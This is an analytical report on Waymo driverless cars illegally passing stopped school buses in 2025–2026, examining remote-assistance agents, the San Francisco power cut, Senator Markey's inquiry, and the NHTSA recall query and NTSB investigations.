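| Software remedy | 5–17 November 2025 | in development in May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |

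The construction zone case is the closer parallel, because the first changes did not solve the problem. Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways for more than five weeks after its cars entered construction zones again, but kept its cars in service when they continued to pass school buses after the November update.

There are practical reasons for treating the cases differently. A car can usually reach its destination without a freeway, and heavy rain is occasional, whereas school buses are on ordinary streets every school day. Crashes at freeway speed are more likely to be fatal, and the people at risk include Waymo's own passengers. Waymo may also have become more cautious by the time of the later decisions, after a winter of federal investigations.

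Still, the flood restrictions applied only at certain times and places, much like Koopman's suggestion to avoid scheduled bus stops when buses were due. Waymo imposed them within a day, after a single incident involving an empty car.

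## February to May 2026: how Waymo's remote assistance works

Senator Markey sent questions about remote workers to Waymo and six other companies on 3 February 2026, four weeks before the NTSB published the exchange from East Oltorf Street. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, signed the company's reply on 17 February. It is the fullest public description of the service that gave the wrong answer in Austin. Waymo's older explainer, *Fleet response* (2024), has more detail on what the workers see. Neither document includes an error rate.

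### From request to answer

Waymo's agents do not watch cars as they drive. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The ADS meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who holds the certification for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene. The tools include live video from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and a rewind function.
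4. The agent replies, on average within seconds of the request, and goes back into the pool to wait for a request from another car.
5. The ADS uses the reply or rejects it.

For the simplest requests, agents check whether a car is occupied or clean. Other requests are factual questions about the road, such as which lane a row of oddly placed cones is supposed to close. Agents can also tell a car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which the ADS normally avoids, to let a truck through a narrow street.

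Waymo has not said which tools the agent in the Austin exchange had for that prompt, or whether the agent used them. If the agent had the tools that Waymo described in 2024, the agent could have watched the lights for a few seconds or rewound the video to a moment before other cars blocked the view. That would make it less likely that the agent answered wrongly because a still image caught the lights between flashes.

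A separate Event Response Team handles crashes. Its members are Waymo's most experienced agents, and all work in the United States. They deal with the police and passengers, arrange towing, and collect photographs, police reports and sensor logs for the reports Waymo has to file. In Santa Monica, the agent also made the 911 call. The ADS should pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an agent confirms it.

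Some jobs still need a person at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer moved a Waymo car after a shooting in Austin. The officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

### Staffing, training and delay

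As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to figures Waymo published that month. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, counting cars that were parked or charging. Roughly half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential and declined to give it to San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

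Agents in the Philippines work for outside vendors under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars operate. All agents attend lectures, practise in simulations that replay real events, and handle live requests under supervision. They retrain every six months, and every three months 45% of them take a random drug and alcohol test.

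Waymo measures agents on correctness and on "handling time". It did not explain how it weighs the two, but an agent who rewinds the video to check an answer will score worse on handling time. Waymo also wrote that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning to live work. That policy works only if Waymo notices the mistake. In Austin a bus camera recorded the result, but many wrong answers would leave no such evidence, and supervisors review only a sample of events.

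In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and spent several days at one of the centres. Waymo reported that the audit confirmed its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo trains its staff as it claims to, but it took place before the Austin incident, and Waymo did not mention any measurement of how often agents answered correctly.

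The median one-way delay was 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad and 150 for the US centres, a difference Markey's office considered significant. But an extra tenth of a second matters little when the car is stationary and a person needs several seconds to read the question and reply, and the wait for a free agent can matter much more.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

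Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars stayed at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The spike began around sunset, but Waymo did not say whether darkness made the signals harder for the ADS to interpret.

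The queue can grow quickly even if demand only slightly exceeds capacity. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents could clear 210 requests a minute. At 230 requests a minute, 300 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes, and a new request would take almost a minute and a half to reach an agent. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published the real ones. Waiting cars also block other traffic, including other Waymo cars, which can lead to more requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

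Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, and its representative cited trade secrets at a meeting with the commission on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 p.m., among 829 cars that had been in the affected area. SFCTA reported this as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the area. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually.

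SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo also answered its hotline for emergency services more slowly because of the surge.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which makes the ADS more likely to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking for confirmation. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Reducing requests makes sense for traffic lights, because a car that waits too long at an intersection can be a hazard. With a school bus, however, the safe response to an unanswered question is to stay put until the bus leaves.

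### The February hearing

The Senate commerce committee held its hearing on driverless cars on 4 February, the day after Markey sent his letters. Peña's written testimony did not mention remote assistance, but under questioning from Markey, Peña revealed that some of the agents worked abroad. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," Peña said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. Markey replied that having people overseas influence American vehicles was a safety issue. Republican Representative Buddy Carter also raised concerns, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

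Markey worried about attacks as well as wrong answers. *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". By Waymo's description of the system, an intruder could not steer the cars. The more realistic danger is that someone could send false answers or stop answering. A lack of answers was enough to leave cars standing in intersections on 20 December. Waymo's defences include encryption, hardware keys for logging in, and automatic transfer of work to another centre if one fails.

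### What the seven companies disclosed

Markey's 14 questions covered what remote workers can do, how often they do it, where they are, how they qualify, and how long the connection takes. Markey also asked about any crash, near miss or similar event to which remote assistance had contributed. The companies' letters and their later answers to the senator's staff provided the following:

| Company | Location of agents | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving | Incidents involving remote advice |
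|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | not given | no | no direct answer |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 | no | withheld |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | no | none |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | no | no direct answer |
| Tesla | Texas, California | not given | last resort, up to 10 mph | no answer |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | no, but has a 2 mph tool | withheld |
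| Zoox | United States | worst case 333 | no | referred to its crash reports |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles needed help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies".

Five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo gave the same reason for withholding information about any incidents that remote assistance had contributed to. The question mentioned crashes, "disengagement" events and near misses, so Waymo could have argued that an illegal pass without a crash did not count. Instead, it treated the whole subject as confidential, and the public learned of the exchange from the NTSB two weeks later.

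The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March. It criticised the secrecy, and singled out Waymo for using overseas agents and not requiring all of them to hold a US licence. The report also treated the variation in delay as a safety risk, but on thin evidence. It cited a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledged that nobody had established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The two tasks are hard to compare because a person steering by video needs to see the road as it is now, whereas an agent describing a parked bus can often work from a picture that is a second old.

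The same day, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's use of remote workers. His letter was more measured than the report. In it, he conceded that remote workers are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also promised a bill with standards for the workers' location and qualifications, the delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Other legislators focused on where remote assistants work. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May that a House transport bill would require them to be in the United States or its territories. The bill's framework is for commercial motor vehicles such as trucks, so it may not apply to Waymo's taxis. A bill before the California Legislature, SB 1246, would require remote assistants for commercial driverless vehicles in the state to be in the United States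 and hold a California licence. That would presumably exclude any of Waymo's Michigan and Arizona staff who have only a local licence.

A rule on location would have made no difference on East Oltorf Street, because the agent was in Michigan. The reporting requirement is the most promising of these proposals, especially if it covered how often agents get each type of question wrong and what the cars do next. A regulator could then see whether overseas agents make more mistakes, which neither Markey nor Waymo has established.

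### Advice that decides the outcome

Waymo's claim that its agents advise and never drive is right as a matter of terminology. The TÜV SÜD auditors also checked whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The tool that comes closest to driving is for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent on the Event Response Team could use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it was out of the lane. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

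But an agent can decide what a car does without touching its controls. The clearest evidence is in Waymo's filing on the power cut, where the company wrote that cars with a question about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". In its letter to Markey, Waymo emphasised that the ADS continues to make its own decisions while a request is open. Both statements can be true, since the ADS may keep deciding to wait, but in practice the agent's reply then sets the car moving. Events in Austin appear to have followed the same order.

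The ability to reject advice does not help much here, because a car with a real need for advice has little basis for rejecting it. Suppose the ADS estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer the question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

Software that acted on the likelier possibility would now drive on. If the ADS had first put the chance at 99%, the same "No" would lower it only to 84%, and the car would stay where it was. The ADS's ability to overrule an agent therefore protects children mainly when it has already recognised the signals.

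Even an 11% risk of driving past boarding children is far too high, so well-designed software would need much stronger evidence to pass a school bus than to wait for it.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's, which is probably wrong because the agent looks through the same cameras. If a passing van hides the stop arms from the ADS, it hides them from the agent too. The 3D picture could make this worse. If it leaves out something the ADS failed to detect, a hurried agent may take that as confirmation that nothing is there.

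An agent answering a brief question comes from a pool and has not seen the approach to the bus, whereas a driver would have watched the bus slow down, switch on its lights and open its door. Rewinding can show the agent some of this, but only if the agent takes the time. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones in visual searches such as baggage screening. If most of the buses in these prompts have their signals off, agents will come to expect that and get used to answering "No".

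Agents would also benefit from knowing how the vehicle will act on their answer. Zoox told Markey that its agents can see what the vehicle intends to do. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with each request. Waymo's written descriptions do not mention either feature for factual questions. An agent might treat a question about a bus's signals as a labelling task, but would probably look again if the question came with the note "the car will drive past this bus if you answer no."

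### Whether human help is rare

The companies reply that their vehicles seldom need help and are safer because it is available. Aurora wrote that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that the raw number of requests was not a meaningful measure because the ADS resolves most of them before an agent replies. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but their share could have fallen without any drop in the total number of interactions.

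Waymo's staffing figures set a loose upper limit on how much help its cars can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week. This comes to less than two minutes of an agent's time per trip, even if no agent were ever idle, which is too little for the secret, continuous supervision that some critics suspect. But if a reply took 15 seconds, the same staff could answer up to seven requests per trip, so the figures do not show that help is rare.

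The argument that human help adds safety is stronger. Without an agent, a car that is unsure about a bus would have to guess, and an agent who is right 95% of the time will usually improve on that guess. When an agent correctly answers "Yes" and the car stays behind the stop arm, the bus camera records no violation, so the public sees mostly the failures.

If requests that the ADS resolves alone make the raw total misleading, Waymo could use data it already has to publish the number of requests in which an agent's reply changed what the car did, along with the share of replies that were wrong. Markey had asked for the proportion of sessions that changed a vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

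## March to December 2026: further incidents and the recall query

On 25 March 2026, another Waymo car passed an Austin ISD bus that had stopped for students. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB confirmed it would add the incident to its open investigation. This brings the total for the school year to at least 26, including the 14 January incident and the 24 the district had counted earlier. At least seven happened after Waymo said it had completed its remedy.

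Neither Talk1370 nor News Radio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus* reported the street, the time, whether the car had stopped first, or whether it had contacted remote assistance. The NTSB had published the exchange from East Oltorf Street three weeks earlier, so a second wrong answer to the same prompt would be harder to excuse.

Talk1370 also wrote that the NTSB was reviewing other incidents in Austin, in which Waymo cars drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one drove the wrong way on the University of Texas campus, but this is doubtful. News Radio KLBJ described similar events as unusual situations of recent weeks, not as part of the federal investigation. In September, the NTSB page on Austin still mentioned neither and limited the investigation's scope to school buses. Talk1370 also misdated the opening of the investigation to 2025.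 The board investigates railway accidents and could have asked Waymo about the crossing, but one local report is weak evidence that it did.

The two stations also disagree about what happened at the crossing. News Radio KLBJ described cars "stopping past" the gates. A car that stops just beyond a gate may still be clear of the rails, which is much less dangerous than driving across them.

Reuters' November report on the recall query, as carried by Claims Journal, mentioned no violations from the school year that began in August 2026. That doesn't prove there were none, since the district's total, 24, dates from January and NHTSA has kept its own counts confidential.

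### Recall query RQ26006

NHTSA opened the query on Friday 6 November and announced it the following Monday. The agency closed PE25013, the preliminary evaluation that began after the Atlanta video, in favour of the new investigation. The evaluation had lasted almost thirteen months, although the target was eight. If the query overruns by as much, it will end in late November 2027 instead of July.

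NHTSA closed its evaluation without clearing Waymo. Waymo conceded the defect in its recall, and the agency is now asking whether the remedy worked.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the most detailed account of NHTSA's opening document. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses whose signals were on. Of those it found during the evaluation, "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software. NHTSA marked both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the total as confidential, so the only visible figure is eight traffic citations from Austin ISD.

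Without newer figures, press reports used older ones. Reuters gave 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) repeated the 19 just after reporting that most incidents came after the update. The 19 come from the district's letter of 20 November 2025, and the latest of them happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the update. A reader could easily mistake them for incidents that the update had failed to prevent. The Atlanta figure also looks out of date, since Blad had reported nine there by January.

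Bot Mutiny could not explain why Reuters' figure of 19 differs from NHTSA's figure of eight. NHTSA's table may include only citations from after the remedy. Seven such incidents in Austin are public, which is close to NHTSA's figure.

The word "majority" suggests that more incidents followed the remedy than the public record contains. If NHTSA counted all 19 of the early Austin incidents and the Atlanta incident of 22 September, a majority would require at least 21 later ones. Public reports include seven from Austin and at most eight from Atlanta, so at least six would be missing. NHTSA may have counted fewer of the early incidents, which would shrink or eliminate the gap. Still, Koopman's suspicion that many incidents go unnoticed in cities without bus cameras looks more plausible than it did in January.

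Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if the cars did not get worse, because the period after it was longer. Austin had about twelve and a half weeks of school before 17 November 2025, and roughly 35 between then and the opening of the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 74% of incidents would have come after the remedy. Any smaller majority would mean that the rate fell, even before allowing for growth in the fleet. If NHTSA's data stop at the end of March 2026, that share would be only about 55%. Without the confidential counts and the dates they cover, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

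A few incidents in which an updated car repeated the earlier miscalculation would be enough for NHTSA to find the remedy inadequate, even without a rate.

### Which cars it covers and where it could lead

The query covers 2,895 cars with the fifth-generation ADS, 172 fewer than the recall did. Waymo may have retired the other 172. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) put the 2,895 cars at nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The share is closer to 65% of the 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the sixth-generation ADS, that Waymo recalled later in November over other faults. The query excludes the newer cars, so NHTSA's findings would not directly establish how they behave around school buses.

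NHTSA can close the query if it is satisfied with the remedy. If it isn't, the query can lead to a demand for a new or expanded recall, according to the TechCrunch article that Bot Mutiny summarised.

In June, for its first freeway recall, Waymo installed software to keep its cars out of closed construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake a police rolling roadblock that was slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Soon afterwards, Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed a second recall.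 The interim remedy is to keep its cars off freeways until it has a better one.

The school bus case has followed the same course through a recall, an update and more incidents, but no regulator has been both able and willing to take the cars off the road. California acted on its own permit and did not have to wait for NHTSA to decide whether the June software was adequate. Texas can also restrict a company's authorisation, but only on the narrower grounds in its statute.

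### "No citations since March"

Responding to the opening of the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It presumably meant citations for passing school buses, which is how St-Pierre summarised the claim. Waymo does receive other tickets; CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) put its Austin total at 83 in July.

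This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the incidents after the remedy could nearly all have happened between 17 November and the end of March, including the one on 25 March.

The claim is some evidence of improvement in Austin, because every general and special education bus there has cameras. If the school calendar was similar to the previous year's, there were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and 9 November. The district had recorded about one violation per school week from the completion of the remedy to mid-January. At that rate Waymo would have expected about 20 citations, and the chance of receiving none would be practically zero. Something must have improved, assuming the district kept citing Waymo as before.

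However, the improvement may have come before March. Only one violation is publicly known from the ten or so school weeks between 14 January and the end of March. At that rate, the next 20 school weeks would bring two violations on average, with about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of none. So the claim is strong evidence that the cars improved during the winter, but rather weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

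A citation also depends on somebody recording the car, reviewing the footage and deciding to issue a ticket. In Atlanta, reports depend on people who happen to film a Waymo breaking the law, so a lack of citations may only mean that nobody was filming.

The rate at which Waymo's cars pass buses with extended stop arms is a better measure than citations. Waymo's engineers found the original fault by noticing a rise in that rate, so they evidently could calculate it without waiting for the police. The company could publish the rate for each month since August 2025, which would be a much more persuasive reply if it is now close to zero.

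St-Pierre reported that Waymo also favoured further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driverless software that can be updated. There is a reasonable case for this, because the recall system developed around parts that a garage replaces once, whereas Waymo changes its software continually. Requiring a formal report on every correction could discourage small improvements. But the only public explanation of how the fault worked came from the school bus recall. If the citations stopped because of a further change in early 2026, Waymo has not explained what it changed or why the November remedy was not enough.

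NHTSA may already have part of the answer, because in a December 2025 letter it asked about any relevant change Waymo might make in the following 120 days. Counted from the letter's date, that period ended on 2 April 2026, just as the run without citations began.

### Why cars kept passing buses

The remedy in the November update was supposed to make staying put a higher priority than clearing the bus's way, but it may not have done so in every situation. Reuters' description of cars that first slow or stop seems to support this, but it refers to the defect in the recall, and the later incidents did not necessarily take that form.

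A separate fault in recognising the signals seems more likely. Some cars in the 2025 videos never slowed down, and Waymo was still studying the buses' lighting patterns in March. One of its two November recalls adds some support. Rivers reported that it addressed a fault across the whole fleet that could keep a car from staying stopped for police hand signals. In that case too, a car stops for a temporary instruction and then sets off too soon. The two faults may be unrelated, but Koopman had asked in January whether driverless cars would struggle with flashing lights and stop signs not on poles. Unlike a stop sign at a junction, one on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand applies only while it is displayed.

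Human error in remote assistance contributed to one known incident, on 12 January. Nobody has reported whether it played a part in the others.

More driving would produce more incidents even if the cars behaved no worse. This will matter more if Waymo expands to 20,000 vehicles, as it reportedly plans to, because a failure rate that now results in one violation a month would result in four or five. Closer attention could also have raised the number of recorded incidents in some cities, but probably not in Austin, where the buses already had cameras before the incidents began. Neither more driving nor closer attention explains why any particular car drove past a bus.

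The cars' own records could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Incomplete remedy | The ADS recognised the signals, calculated that it was in the way and drove on |
| Fault in recognition | The ADS registered the signals as off, or registered them too late to stop |
| Error in remote assistance | An agent gave a wrong answer and the car then moved |
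| More driving | Encounters with stopped buses rose, while the share that ended in a violation did not |

If the last row were the full explanation, the update would not have reduced the failure rate at all.

Waymo could also replay its recordings in simulation. If the current software stops correctly when given the sensor data from autumn 2025, the original fault is probably gone. Running the August and November versions on recordings of the later incidents would show whether the update made any difference in those cases.

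Answers to NHTSA's December 2025 questions would provide much of this evidence, but the questions cover only the 1 December incident, one of seven known in Austin after the remedy. For the query, NHTSA will need to request the same material on the other six, unless it has already done so.

The public evidence best fits the explanation that the November update corrected one fault but left at least one other, probably in recognising the signals, and that Waymo then reduced the remaining problem over the winter. If cars sent agents more questions because they could not read the signals reliably, the agents' wrong answers would be part of the same problem. This explanation relies heavily on the timing, and a few of the confidential records could disprove it.

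### Where the investigations stand

None of the open proceedings had produced a public conclusion by early November 2026.

| Proceeding | Subject | Latest known status | Target for completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA PE25013 | school buses | closed in November 2026 in favour of the query | June 2026 |
| NHTSA RQ26006 | adequacy of the school bus remedy | open | July 2027 |
| NHTSA PE26001 | Santa Monica crash | no outcome reported | September 2026 |
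| NTSB, Austin | school buses | under investigation | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| NTSB, Santa Monica | the crash of 23 January | under investigation | about the same |

NHTSA's evaluation, PE26001, has passed its eight-month target. The target is not a legal deadline, and NHTSA could have extended the evaluation for ordinary reasons. Reuters mentioned the evaluation on 9 November without giving a result. In September, both NTSB pages still carried the warning about preliminary information.

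The NTSB can also miss its targets. On 31 March 2026, six days after the latest known Austin incident, the board met to consider two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which drivers had been using Ford's hands-free driving system. The investigation had taken about 25 months to reach that meeting. An Austin investigation of the same length would end in February 2028.

At such a meeting, the board concludes an investigation by adopting findings, a probable cause and recommendations. The Ford system assists a driver who remains responsible for the car, so much of what the board decides about it will not apply to a car with nobody inside. The 2018 Tempe crash is a closer precedent for Austin, because it also involved an ADS and a human whose job was to catch its mistakes.

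In that case the board took 20 months. It gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The contributing factors it listed included the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate safety culture, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In a report on Austin, the board could likewise name the agent's wrong answer as the probable cause but direct most of its criticism at Waymo, which headlines about "human error" would leave out.

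### What happens to NTSB recommendations

The NTSB wrote that it intends to issue recommendations to prevent similar incidents. Their effect will depend heavily on who receives them.

NHTSA has a poor record of responding to the board's recommendations. Two of the six recommendations on Koopman's list of unacceptable federal responses came from the Tempe investigation. The board wanted NHTSA to require companies that test driverless cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, and then to evaluate them itself. NHTSA preferred to keep the assessments voluntary. In another recommendation on the list, made after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the board asked for a way to verify that driver-assistance systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. The board rated some other responses acceptable.

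Koopman rightly argues that even a recommendation nobody follows has value, because it documents what the industry ought to be doing. Such a recommendation could help a state regulator or another company's engineers, but it is less useful to a school district that wants the cars to stop this year.

A recommendation to Waymo could take effect much sooner than a new rule. If the board asked the company to keep its cars stationary whenever an agent's answer conflicts with what the sensors detect, Waymo could make the change through a software update. The company would also find it hard to refuse publicly after describing itself as a committed party to the investigation.

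The most ambitious option is a federal driving test for the software. Koopman suggested that NHTSA add criteria to its vehicle safety standards for school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He conceded that a road test cannot prove a car safe, but it could keep plainly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA a clearer basis for a recall if a car that had passed the test broke the same rule in traffic. The test would have to include difficult cases, such as a bus on the far side of a five-lane street with traffic passing in front of its stop arms. Waymo's cars stop correctly for many school buses, so a test with one clearly visible bus on an empty road would probably not have caught the problem in Austin.
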